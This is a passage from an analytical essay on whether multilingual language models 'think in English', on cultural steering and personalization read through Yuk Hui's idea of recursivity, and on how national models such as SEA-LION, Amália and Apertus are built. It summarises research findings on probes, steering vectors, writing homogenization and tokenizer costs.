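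Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space "an architectural property", which goes a little beyond their evidence. All their models had the same general design and learned by predicting the next token, so either the design or the training method could be responsible. A four-layer model did not show the pattern. The models were also tiny, with at most 178 million weights, although a version of Llama with a billion weights gave a similar curve.

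### When the instruments disagree

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer encodes information the same way as the last one. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested how much depends on that assumption by applying three probes to the same hidden states, across up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first is the ordinary logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer before decoding. Instead of decoding words, the third records where each language's states usually lie and identifies which language's cluster a new state falls into.

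The three probes disagreed systematically. On ordinary exam questions, the logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the other two did, and the gap was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. A researcher testing the word *fleur* might therefore report English with one probe and French or Chinese with another.

The evidence does not establish that latent English was an artifact. Wendler and colleagues had already rejected the tuned lens because it learns to predict the final output, so it would turn "flower" into 花 even if the layer held the English word. The third probe may be biased towards the input language, because it learns from states labelled with that language. Bayazit and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for judging the probes. When they scored only known translations, English remained a strong competitor in Llama 2, a weaker one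 in Aya and the weakest in the Swiss model Apertus. Rankings of models by how much they use English internally therefore look more reliable than any figure for a particular model.

They also found that training chatbots to follow instructions produced little systematic shift toward English in their internal processing, and that much larger changes occurred during pretraining. If raters from English-speaking countries make chatbots more individualist, as suspected earlier, they probably do so without shifting the latent language toward English.

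Martins and Dunn dispute the claim that the middle layers are neutral between languages. They passed 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through a small Llama model and computed the average internal state for each language. In the layers they report in detail, 98% or 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A simple classifier could also distinguish 200 languages using only the states, scoring 0.91 out of 1 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in every other layer. Sentences that could be either Portuguese or Spanish moved toward Spanish in later layers, so a pivot language need not be English, even in an American model.

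These results sound incompatible with a shared space, but they are not. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for the language:

| | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| flower | (5, 1) | (5, −1) |
| stone | (−5, 1) | (−5, −1) |

The average French state is (0, 1) and the average Chinese state is (0, −1). *Fleur* is closer to the French average, so a classifier could identify its language every time. But *fleur* is only 2 units from 花 and 10 units from the French word for stone. A classifier can therefore identify the language of every state even when translations share a concept. Zhong and colleagues found something like this in Swallow. They averaged the change in state from a middle layer to the last layer over 30 words. Adding this average to the middle-layer states of English words turned them into their Japanese equivalents, and only a small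 part of each state changed much. Martins and Dunn accept that their findings do not rule out shared concepts.

### Reasoning aloud in another language

The latent language is hidden, but researchers can directly choose the language in which a reasoning model writes its intermediate text. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked four models 100 open-ended questions in English. They started the written reasoning in one of fifteen languages and required the final answer in English. Each model answered every question fifteen times, and another program grouped equivalent answers together. The distinct score is the number of groups divided by the number of answers.

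Switching the reasoning from English to another language raised the score by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points on average. For the smallest model, it rose from 28.6% to 36.0%, or from about 4.3 different answers in fifteen to 5.4. With Hebrew, that model gave 6.2 different answers in fifteen. Languages whose states were farther from the English ones tended to produce more variety, and answer quality fell only slightly.

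If language only expressed a fixed line of thought, changing the language should have made no difference. But a model may simply be less certain in a language it has been trained on less, and uncertainty makes its answers more varied. The smallest model's score for Chinese fits this explanation. It was only 29.0%, barely above English, and the model comes from a Chinese company that presumably trained it on plenty of Chinese.

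When Xu and Zhang drew each answer from reasoning in a different language, the answers covered a wider range of cultural knowledge and values than when they increased randomness, asked for diversity or varied the language of the prompt. Scatter alone does not easily explain this last result. It suggests that some culturally specific material is easier to reach through its own language. The method is also a simple way to make one model more Overton-pluralistic.

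### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that a model "thinks in English" can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The claim that intermediate states decode to English words is about a probe's output, so supporting it requires several probes that agree on the same states. The evidence is fairly strong for Llama 2. It is weaker for models with more varied training, where the result depends on the probe.

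A multilingual model might organize concepts as English does. English separates "flower" from "blossom", whereas French can use *fleur* and Chinese 花 for both. A model organized like English would keep the two apart even when translating from French to Chinese, where neither language needs the distinction. Testing this would require many such cases, but the logit lens experiments mostly avoided them. Wendler and colleagues, for instance, chose Chinese words with a single English equivalent and left words that cover several concepts to later work.

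The evidence for this second claim is therefore indirect. English steering vectors work best, and the finding that some models barely changed their reading of "this" and "that" between Chinese and English is at least consistent with the claim. But Harrasse and colleagues found features in one of their models that linked the Arabic word *qalb*, "heart", to an older sense of change or transformation. English has no such link, so at least some of that model's organization came from Arabic.

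Neither of the other claims implies that **the values a model expresses are Anglophone**. An English translation of Confucius still teaches duty to parents, and a model could work entirely in Korean and recommend personal freedom, especially if its Korean text began as English web pages. To show that latent English causes Anglophone values, researchers would have to switch the latent language, hold everything else fixed and see whether the values change. Schut and colleagues say only that an English-centred space may lead to Western biases.

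The closest test is by Zhong and colleagues, who asked models in Japanese when the school year starts in Japan. Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, when the American school year starts, and the right answer, April, appeared only in the later layers. September appeared in one layer of Swallow and in none of LLM-jp's. The example shows a foreign default, but it concerns a fact rather than a value. Llama 2 still reached the right answer, whereas a question about values has no right answer that could correct the default in the later layers.

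| Claim | What would test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| States decode to English words | Probes that agree on the same states | Fairly strong for Llama 2; mixed for more multilingual models |
| Concepts follow English distinctions | Words that languages divide up differently | Indirect, with at least one counterexample from Arabic |
| Latent English makes values Anglophone | Changing only the latent language and measuring values | Very little; Xu and Zhang changed the written reasoning instead |

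### A neutral space would still be a single space

If future models turn out to have a middle space that is neutral between languages, where *fleur*, 花 and "flower" all lead to the same representation, speakers of small languages would gain a lot. Llama 2 could translate into Chinese after seeing very little of it, presumably because it could reuse what it had learned from English. A model trained only on a small language would have nothing to reuse. A neutral middle space would also greatly weaken the criticism that English dominates multilingual models.

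Hui's worry would remain, because he objects to monotechnology and not just to American or English technology. A single space that represents every culture's concepts is a good candidate for a universal system. Harrasse and colleagues connect their findings to the "Platonic hypothesis", which holds that models converge on the same abstract representation of the world. If that is right, even models trained separately may not develop different internal representations. *The Same but Different* offers some support. It compared English and Chinese models, including monolingual ones, and found evidence that they use the same internal circuit for grammatical processes the two languages share.

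Hui could reply that a shared space is a technical tendency, like the roundness of wheels, and that technical facts can still vary within it. The comparison holds only if the convergence follows from the nature of the world. It might instead result from developers' choice to train models by next-token prediction on large collections of web text. None of these experiments compares different learning methods, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

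They also reveal little about the concepts that matter most to Hui. Researchers can look for 花 in a shared space because "flower" is a good translation of it, but *dao* has no such equivalent. A model might place *dao* between "way", "method" and "path", translate it acceptably, and still lack the understanding that the butcher in the *Zhuangzi* is meant to have. Checking this would require tests that use concepts that translate badly, with speakers of the language judging the results.

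The layered structure lets developers change the language a model answers in by retraining only its last layers. Tamo and colleagues did this with Qwen and BLOOM, retraining 3% to 5% of the models' weights. The share of answers in the requested language rose from under 20% to over 98%, about as much as with retraining the whole model, without reducing accuracy. A company could sell the result as a local model even though only its last few layers had changed. Swallow's extra training also brought Japanese into the middle layers, but Swallow still started from Llama 2's weights and learned by the same method.

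## Personalization and cultural steering: do they absorb difference?

Developers can adapt a model's values as well as its language, often without any retraining. *Cultural steering* means moving a model's behaviour toward a culture through prompts, further training or changes to its internal activations. Personalization similarly adapts a model to a single user. Someone who shares Hui's outlook could object that both turn human differences into raw material for one growing system, even though they look like ways of respecting those differences. The objection rests on his concept of recursivity.

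### From a thermostat to a learning machine

A system is recursive when it takes the results of its own operation, including surprises, as input and adjusts itself. Hui describes recursivity in *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) as "the looping movement of returning to itself in order to determine itself". He told Lovink (2019), in *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, that the loop is more like a spiral than a repetition, because each turn differs from the last. In an earlier version of the interview, *On Recursivity and Contingency* (Lovink, 2019), he uses "recursivity" as "a general name for feedback". Contingency is anything that could have gone otherwise, such as an accident, an error or noise.

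A mechanical watch has no such loop. As Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, points out, the whole watch stops when one gear fails. A thermostat has a simple loop. If T is the room's temperature and T* the tenant's setting, the heater's power whenever T is below T* is

u = k(T* − T),

where k sets how strongly it reacts. When the tenant opens a window, T falls and the heater works harder. If the tenant opens the window again the next day, the thermostat reacts in exactly the same way, because it has learned nothing.

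A learning thermostat also changes its own rule. Suppose it keeps an estimate b of how far the temperature drops at seven each morning, and updates it daily:

b ← b + η(d − b),

where d is the drop it measured that day and η sets how fast it learns. If the tenant airs the room every morning, the drop is 4 degrees and η is 0.5, the estimate goes from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and the heating starts early to compensate. An event that used to disturb the system now improves it. Hui says that a living organism can "absorb contingency and render it valuable", and that machine learning can too.

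A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so the feedback loop depends on the company, which can train the next version on users' conversations and ratings. Hui notes that learning machines still need people to tell right decisions from wrong ones, and that low-paid workers in developing countries do this for ChatGPT.

Hui's essay mainly criticizes people who see ChatGPT as an old-fashioned machine. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, and concluded that following rules is not understanding. Hui objects that Searle had a linear, eighteenth-century machine in mind. This doesn't obviously refute Searle, since the rulebook could include rules for revising itself and the man would still know no Chinese. But a system can learn from people's differences without understanding them, so the worry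 about absorption applies whether Searle or Hui is right.

### The absorption argument

Consider again the block of flats with one boiler. Suppose the boiler's owner records every tenant's settings and habits. The owner can then serve both the tenant who likes 17 degrees and the one who likes 23 better than before. Fewer tenants will bother to install a stove, and the owner can bid for the block next door. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

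1. The system records users' differences as data.
2. It uses the data to adjust.
3. The better fit extends its reach.
4. Its purposes and its owner stay the same.
5. So recognizing difference strengthens a single system.

Hui does not set out these steps himself, but he warns Lovink of a "totalizing tendency" in technologies that work like organisms, and gives social credit systems as an example.

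### What the system records

The simplest technique is a cultural prompt, in which the user tells the model about their culture, for example "I am from South Korea". Memory automates this by saving facts from earlier conversations, or building a profile from them, and adding them to later prompts. If the eldest child with the job offer once mentioned that their mother was ill, the chatbot could take it into account months later. Fine-tuning on cultural data, such as survey answers or local writing, affects everyone who uses that copy of the model. Steering vectors, which researchers also used to study latent languages, can shift a model's values without retraining.

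All four techniques turn a difference into data, so the first premise holds, although a user who runs an open-weight model at home can keep the data there. The second premise holds less consistently. A cultural prompt works like the simple thermostat, because the system starts over in the next conversation. Memory works like the learning thermostat, but it adapts the system to only one user. The system as a whole learns only if the company trains later models on what users reveal, which depends on its data policy rather than on the technique.

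The adjustment can also work poorly. For example, naming the user's country barely improved how well GPT-5.4's answers matched those of real respondents. For now, many users might complain that the system takes too little account of how they differ from other users.

### Steering a model across the cultural map

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) test a more direct intervention in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*. They tried to move each of three small open-weight models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, toward the position of Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam on the Inglehart–Welzel map.

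Direct survey questions gave them trouble. When the prompt included a detailed national profile, Llama refused 30% of the questions, and 40% of Qwen's answers sat at 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale. They therefore turned the survey's topics into 600 dilemmas with two options each. Instead of asking how important religion is, for example, one dilemma asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The researchers read off the scores z₊ and z₋ that the model gave to the two options and computed

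P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋)),

the probability of the more secular or more self-expressive choice. To check the dilemmas, they gave matching ones to 65 Vietnamese people. Direct survey answers significantly predicted choices for six of the ten topics, so the method measures some values better than others.

Each steering vector is the average difference in a model's hidden state between seeing 300 dilemmas with one option and seeing them with the other. The vector represents a direction on the map and contains no information about any country, so Denmark and Vietnam differ only in how far along it they are. On average, combining a vector with a prompt containing a country profile based on survey results brought all three models closer to the real countries than either did alone. Prompts alone did not bring Llama significantly closer.

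The vectors had side effects. Ideally, steering a model toward traditional values would not affect its position between survival and self-expression. Dang and colleagues measured the spillover with an entanglement ratio,

E = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|,

which was between 0.72 and 0.81 for vectors alone. So a developer who made a chatbot more traditional, perhaps to give duties to parents more weight, would probably also make it less trusting and less accepting of homosexuality. Adding the country profile reduced the ratio to 0.53 for Llama but only to 0.73 and 0.74 for the others.

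Dang and colleagues note that the two axes are also correlated across real countries, at 0.474, so the models may have learned a real pattern. That is plausible, but a correlation between countries does not justify the side effect for any particular person, since many people both support their parents and accept homosexuality. The coupling may also be tighter in the models than among countries. If the two axes had the same spread, a correlation of 0.474 would mean that a one-unit shift on one axis goes with a shift of about half a unit on the other, compared with three-quarters in the models.

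Steering also reduced accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Gemma's score fell from 60.8% to 53.0% in the worst case, and Qwen's from 73.4% to 70.0%. These models have only three or four billion weights, and larger ones might behave differently.

The experiment supports the first premise because it records a culture as two coordinates, each an average for a whole country, and leaves out anything that does not affect them.

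### What drafts do to people's writing

If adaptation absorbs difference, one might expect a system that ignores culture to leave people's differences alone. Two experiments suggest the opposite.

Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss for leave. Some of them received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions for food and festivals included pizza and Christmas. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists by cosine similarity,

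cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. A program that guessed the writer's country from the text was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of the change was general homogenization rather than Westernization. But similarity between the countries rose more, and Indians moved toward Americans' natural style more than Americans moved toward Indians'.

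In an experiment reported in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each write three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote one alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Without AI, the Japanese emails had more of these markers than the American ones.

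| Writers | Average change with the direct draft | Average change with the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3.70 | 0.23 |
| American | 0.53 | 4.90 |

The table gives the size of each change in markers per 100 words, regardless of direction. Drafts that clashed with people's own norms changed people's style far more than drafts that matched them, and Americans were as susceptible as Japanese people. Some of this effect is almost automatic, because people kept most of whatever draft they received. Sakai and colleagues also chose drafts with the greatest possible contrast, so everyday tools probably have smaller effects. Still, the result is a serious problem for the absorption argument, because a draft that ignores how Japanese people write to their bosses would erase that style faster than one that takes it into account.

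The fitting draft may preserve differences between countries while reducing differences within them. Japanese participants given the same scenario and style all saw the same draft, and when the style was indirect, an average of about 90% of the words in their final emails came from it. Those emails must have been very similar, although Sakai and colleagues did not report this. Zhang and colleagues found a comparable trade-off in models. Training on survey answers raised alignment scores but reduced the variation between people.

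Both experiments also offer evidence on whether people use a system more when it fits them better. Japanese writers kept slightly more of the fitting draft than of the clashing one (90.4% against 86.9%), while Americans showed no significant difference. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%, although the suggestions suited Indians less well. A good fit seems to help a little, but people rely heavily on systems that fit them badly. Neither experiment followed anyone over time, so the third premise remains mostly a guess about markets.

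People's goals also affect how varied their AI-assisted writing is. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write product pitches, half of them with a chatbot. They rewarded some for quality and others for originality. Among chatbot users, those rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches and copied less of the chatbot's text. The stories showed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even when rewarded for originality, chatbot users produced less varied texts than people who wrote alone. People with more experience of AI relied on it more and produced more similar texts, so familiarity with AI may not make people's writing more varied.

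### Whether the models themselves converge

People who dislike one system's influence would gain little by switching to another that gave the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses per request from each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82. The American GPT-4o and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3 had an average similarity of 0.81, and their advertisements for phone cases shared whole phrases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that time is a river, while a smaller group of responses used weaving.

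A re-evaluation, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), makes these numbers less alarming. It notes that the original baseline was responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher. The paper instead examines pairs of responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8.

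That leaves a smaller but real effect, because 61.2% of the original pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also confirmed that the river dominates, appearing in 80.5% of responses from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of those re-examined from the original experiment, where weaving accounted for only 3.3%.

Nobody knows whether people would do better. Time as a river is a very old human metaphor, and when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, they suspected that a majority were AI-generated. They also found that a prompt asking for startling imagery reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

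The evidence is also limited for localized models because Jiang and colleagues drew their requests from English conversations. A Korean and an American model might agree in English and still differ in Korean. If the similarity extends to other languages, switching models would protect people less than it appears to, and the models might also make the same mistakes at the same time.

### The good teacher

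Even if all its premises were true, the argument might also apply to cases where its conclusion seems wrong. A piano teacher might notice that one pupil has small hands and another learns best by ear, take notes, and change the lessons. The teacher becomes better at teaching and gains more pupils, but still teaches the piano and still owns the studio. Every premise holds in this case, but few people would object that the teacher had absorbed the pupils' differences.

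The teacher seems harmless for reasons missing from the argument. Pupils can ask for jazz instead of Bach, they can take their skills to another teacher, and a good teacher hopes they will eventually manage alone. The argument supports a troubling conclusion only if we add the premise that users can neither change the system's purposes nor leave with what they have put into it. It is then a sound complaint about many commercial chatbots, but no longer an objection to adaptation as such.

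Hui could answer that machines have a narrower kind of purpose than teachers do. In a conversation with Barry Schwabsky in e-flux, he says that cybernetic logic is always directed toward an end, and that this end is calculable when AI writes a poem. He contrasts it with *shanshui* logic, named after Chinese landscape painting, in which a similar looping movement leads to something incalculable. His description of AI fits how developers train models, since training maximizes a score, but it fits less well with how people use them. Someone who asks a model for ten bad poems to help them write a good one, for example, is not trying to maximize that score.

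### Turning absorption into adoption

Users gain a good deal from these systems. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indians finished their texts 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, although Indians gained less from each suggestion they accepted. GPT-4o also switched to Indian suggestions once the text had an Indian context. In Dang and colleagues' experiment, the detailed country profile outperformed a bare instruction most clearly for Vietnam and India. A minority that refused all adaptation would lose these gains and still have to use the majority's defaults unless it had its own system.

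Hui does not ask for such a refusal. He writes in his ChatGPT essay that technology should help users realize their potential instead of "reducing them to patterns of consumption", and that people should integrate machines with diverse human realities. In his terms, people would then adopt the system for their own ends rather than adapt to it.

Steering vectors could help, because they are small and anyone with an open-weight model and modest computing power can make them. Suppose a fishing town wants a chatbot to help with disputes over boats, nets and inheritance. Its residents could write a few hundred dilemmas from their own experience and choose the values at stake, instead of using the two axes of an international survey. They could then compute a vector from the dilemmas, test it, and revise or delete it if they disagreed with the results.

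For this to count as adoption, the town would need to run the model itself or have an enforceable right to set the steering on someone else's. It would also need to decide whether the provider may train on its dilemmas and conversations, and be able to move to another model without starting again. A vector made for Qwen will not work in Gemma, whose hidden states have a different structure, but the town could reuse its written dilemmas to make a new one. Individual users would similarly need a readable copy of a chatbot's memory that they can correct, delete or take to another service.

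Even if a town controls its chatbot's steering vectors, it still has to decide who should use them. Dang and colleagues warn that the same vector can push a model away from a culture as well as toward it. A council could use one to make the chatbot more deferential to authority, and residents who disagreed might not know. They would need to see which vectors were active and be able to switch them off.

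Steering is also technically limited because it relies on directions that a model has already learned, and even then it seems to have little effect on some models, such as Llama. If the training text contained almost nothing about how the town's fishers judge a fair catch, the dilemmas might produce a vector for some broader idea, such as respect for tradition. The town would then have to train the model further or build another one.

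## How national and regional language models are built

A community that cannot steer an existing model far enough can train its own, or have someone train one for it. Developers of localized models take four main routes, listed here from least to most independent:

1. *A system prompt on a foreign model.* The developer writes standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Only the input changes. If a company sells the model as a service, it can alter or withdraw it at any time.
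2. *Fine-tuning an open-weight model.* The developer can run the result on its own computers. The weights shift, but the design, most of the knowledge from pretraining and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) stay the same.
3. *Continued pretraining.* The developer resumes next-token prediction on billions of tokens of local text and then fine-tunes. This can add knowledge and change the latent language, as it did in the Japanese model Swallow. The developer can also replace the tokenizer, though this is difficult.
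4. *Training from scratch.* The developer starts with random weights and chooses all the text. The design is usually still the standard one.

Training a model from scratch takes far more computing than the other routes. AI Singapore, which builds the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia, used about 6,000 processor-hours (32 processors for 187 hours) to continue the pretraining of its largest recent model. SK Telecom used roughly 1.8 million, about 300 times as many, to train A.X K1, the predecessor of A.X K2, from scratch. It ran at least 1,024 processors of the same type for about 73 days.

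Most governments therefore start from someone else's model. As of June 2026, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 21 government-supported projects that train models from scratch. Another 25 name an existing model as their base, and 14 of these use Llama, from the American company Meta. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) adds that all the models trained from scratch are far behind the best general ones.

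Fine-tuning alone can do very little to make a model write in a national variety of a language. In *AMALIA Technical Report*, Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues (2026) tested Gervásio, a version of Llama 3.1 that another team had fine-tuned for European Portuguese. When told to write in that variety, both Gervásio and the ordinary Llama wrote mostly Brazilian Portuguese. Gervásio scored 24.7 out of 100 for using European Portuguese, and the ordinary Llama scored 27.8.

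### Why the same sentence costs more in Tamil

Computers store text as bytes. The word *flower* takes up six bytes, and so does the Tamil word for flower, பூ, whose two characters take three each. A common kind of tokenizer starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, the tokenizer soon merges *flower* into one token but may never merge the bytes of பூ, which then takes up six tokens.

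*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports a gap of this kind. The tokenizer of Nemotron 3, the model from the American company Nvidia on which the latest SEA-LION models build, needs about five times as many tokens for Tamil, Khmer and Lao as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. Take a Tamil sentence that used to need 20 tokens and now needs 100:

- A service that charges by the token charges five times as much for it.
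- A model that can read 128,000 tokens at once can take in only a fifth as much Tamil text.
- A layer that compares every token with every other makes 100² = 10,000 comparisons instead of 20² = 400, or 25 times as many.

Training also becomes less efficient, since a billion tokens now contain a fifth as much Tamil. Replacing the tokenizer would solve this, but a model has separate weights for each token, and those for new tokens would start untrained, so AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokenizer. AI Singapore warns in its report that more Tamil text may bring diminishing returns, although the larger model's score in Tamil still rose from 21.83 to 56.35 out of 100. An inefficient tokenizer therefore seems to make improvement much harder without preventing it.

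Developers who start from scratch can choose a fairer tokenizer. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how they did this for Apertus, a Swiss model. They compared four existing tokenizers on 55 languages, partly by the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If language *i* needs cᵢ tokens for the same text, and c̄ is the average over *n* languages, the usual formula is

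G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢ − cⱼ| / (2n²c̄).

G is 0 when every language needs the same number of tokens. When two languages need 20 and 100 tokens, it is 160/480, or about 0.33. The Swiss team trained its model from scratch but adapted its tokenizer, and therefore its vocabulary, from the French company Mistral, whose tokenizer had the lowest G.

Faisal (2026) reports in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* that the Indian start-up Chariot maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters, which cuts the number of tokens for Indian text by a factor of 2.5. This works because many Indian scripts have different signs for the same sounds.

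### Building on someone else's model

AI Singapore develops the SEA-LION models to improve linguistic and cultural support for Southeast Asia, which general models serve unevenly. The two latest models have 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. AI Singapore trained the smaller one on a further 150 billion tokens and the larger one on a further 33.5 billion, using a mix of Southeast Asian questions and answers, translations to and from English, mathematics and code.

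A larger Nvidia model then served as a teacher. SEA-LION wrote answers, and training moved its choice of each token toward the teacher's. Many of the questions were Southeast Asian, but the standard for a good answer came partly from an American model.

AI Singapore has changed its base model repeatedly. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes versions built on Llama and on Google's Gemma, and *OpenSeal* (2026) lists later ones built on Gemma and the Chinese model Qwen. AI Singapore thus depends on somebody releasing a good open-weight model, but not on any particular company. If Nvidia stopped publishing its weights, AI Singapore could keep its existing models and build the next one on another base.

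Amália, Portugal's model, is based on EuroLLM, an open European model with 9 billion weights. Simplício and colleagues redid the last phase of EuroLLM's pretraining to give priority to European Portuguese, which is much scarcer online than Brazilian Portuguese. They began with 195 terabytes from Portugal's public web archive and removed Brazilian web addresses, duplicates and low-quality text. This left 5.8 billion tokens, only about 5% of the text in this phase.

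Portuguese also made up about a sixth of the fine-tuning data, and a Gemma model wrote many of the Portuguese answers. A linguist wrote 200 examples by hand, on topics such as idioms and wordplay. *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Portugal launched Amália publicly in the summer of 2026.

### Starting from scratch

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text was not in English. The team wanted a model that anyone could inspect and reproduce, that respected the wishes of website owners, and that served more languages. They published the weights, the code and the means to rebuild the data. They listed possible Swiss sources but did not use them in pretraining, so Apertus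 is Swiss more in its ownership and rules than in its training data.

Germany's Soofi S was trained on 27 trillion tokens in a Munich data centre. In *AI made in Germany*, Ermisch (2026) writes that its developers, six research institutes and two start-ups, also publish their data and want to reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies. According to Ermisch, this goal came to seem urgent when users outside the United States suddenly lost access to an Anthropic model in June 2026. Ermisch says that Soofi S did better than similar models on German tasks but gives no figures.

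India supports several teams at once. 김 (2026) reports in *인도도 독자 AI 키운다…세계 각국 기술 자립 속도전*, for ZDNet Korea, that India had selected 20 model projects by August. One produced Eka-1, a model with 26.3 billion weights that focuses on 22 Indian languages and about 20 others, including Burmese. Its final training run cost two to three million dollars, and all the research cost about four times as much. (Votee's Cantonese model cost only about $250,000, its founder told Gordon.) Sarvam has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights.

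Chariot-1 followed in late November, with up to 11 billion weights. The government had presented Eka-1 more than three weeks earlier, although Faisal calls Chariot-1 India's first homegrown model. Sarvam also sells tools that others can build with. *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) describes a platform for banks, government departments and start-ups. It includes datasets on Indian law and finance and supports mixed languages such as Hinglish (Hindi and English).

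South Korea's programme is the most ambitious in scale. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, uses 33 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its developers said they wanted to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models" and to model Korean language and culture in depth. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage remain in the competition. Upstage's model beat DeepSeek in Korean conversation, one of the better results for a localized model against a general model of the same year.

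### Fluency, knowledge or values

Local training improves fluency. Simplício and colleagues gave models 200 conversations that fit either European or Brazilian Portuguese, told them to write in the European variety, and had another AI model score the results. They also tested the models on questions from Portugal's national school exams in six subjects.

| Model | Writes European Portuguese | National exams |
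|---|---|---|
| Amália | 95.9 | 68.4 |
| EuroLLM, its base | 70.5 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) | 88.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion weights) | 18.9 | 82.8 |

Qwen scored much higher than Amália on Portuguese school exams, although it writes in Brazilian Portuguese. The exams include mathematics and biology, so they partly measure general ability. But Qwen also scored higher on open questions in the subject of Portuguese (77.3 against 66.0). Amália did best on vocabulary and on expressions whose meaning depends on the culture. Qwen, a Chinese model, may be the better homework tutor if its Brazilian spelling is acceptable.

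The evidence on local knowledge is mixed. The smaller Apertus beat a Llama model of the same size on questions about Switzerland, 63.1% to 60.0%, but lost on a general knowledge test, 60.9% to 72.4%. The larger Apertus lost on both, by 7 points on Switzerland and 18 on general knowledge. Apertus is therefore relatively better on Swiss questions, but a stronger general model can still score higher on them. Apertus's advantage may be partly linguistic, since the questions come in five languages, including Romansh, a national language with about 60,000 speakers.

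*SEA-LION-v4.8* reports scores for cultural understanding in seven languages. The larger model scored higher than its base model in all seven, rising from 48.82 to 67.85 in Indonesian, for example. The smaller one improved in four, fell in Tamil and Thai, and stayed at zero in Burmese, which is no better than guessing. The larger model's base had also scored zero in Burmese. A model that can barely read a language will fail any test in it, so some of the improvement in cultural scores probably comes from better reading.

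The Filipino results also show that a higher score on a cultural test does not establish that a model learned the culture from a large body of local writing. The larger model's cultural score rose from 53.07 to 71.72, although the extra pretraining had no text specifically in Filipino. Fine-tuning did include Filipino examples, and the model may have carried over skills from other languages.

There is least evidence about values, because most of these cultural tests measure what a model knows. The closest to a test of values is KALAHI, part of the Filipino score, in which a model must respond appropriately to everyday situations that native speakers helped write. But KALAHI tests whether a model can behave suitably in the Philippines, which a tactful foreigner could do without sharing local values. Chinese models give American-leaning answers to questionnaires, and EXAONE makes errors about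 Korean voters. These results give little reason to expect a locally developed model to hold local values.

One reason may be that these models learn how to answer from other models. Gemma wrote answers for Amália, and Nvidia's model graded SEA-LION. If those models both favor self-expression and personal autonomy, a local model could pick up the same values even if it is fluent in Portuguese or Thai. A developer could test this fairly easily by putting the same dilemmas to the base model, the finished model and a sample of local people, then checking whether the finished model's answers were closer to the local people's than the base model's were.

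### Whose culture a national model represents

Apertus has the most explicitly defined set of target values. Its developers wrote an eleven-article Swiss AI Charter based on Swiss traditions such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, an average of 97.3% of those with an opinion on an article agreed that chatbots should follow it.

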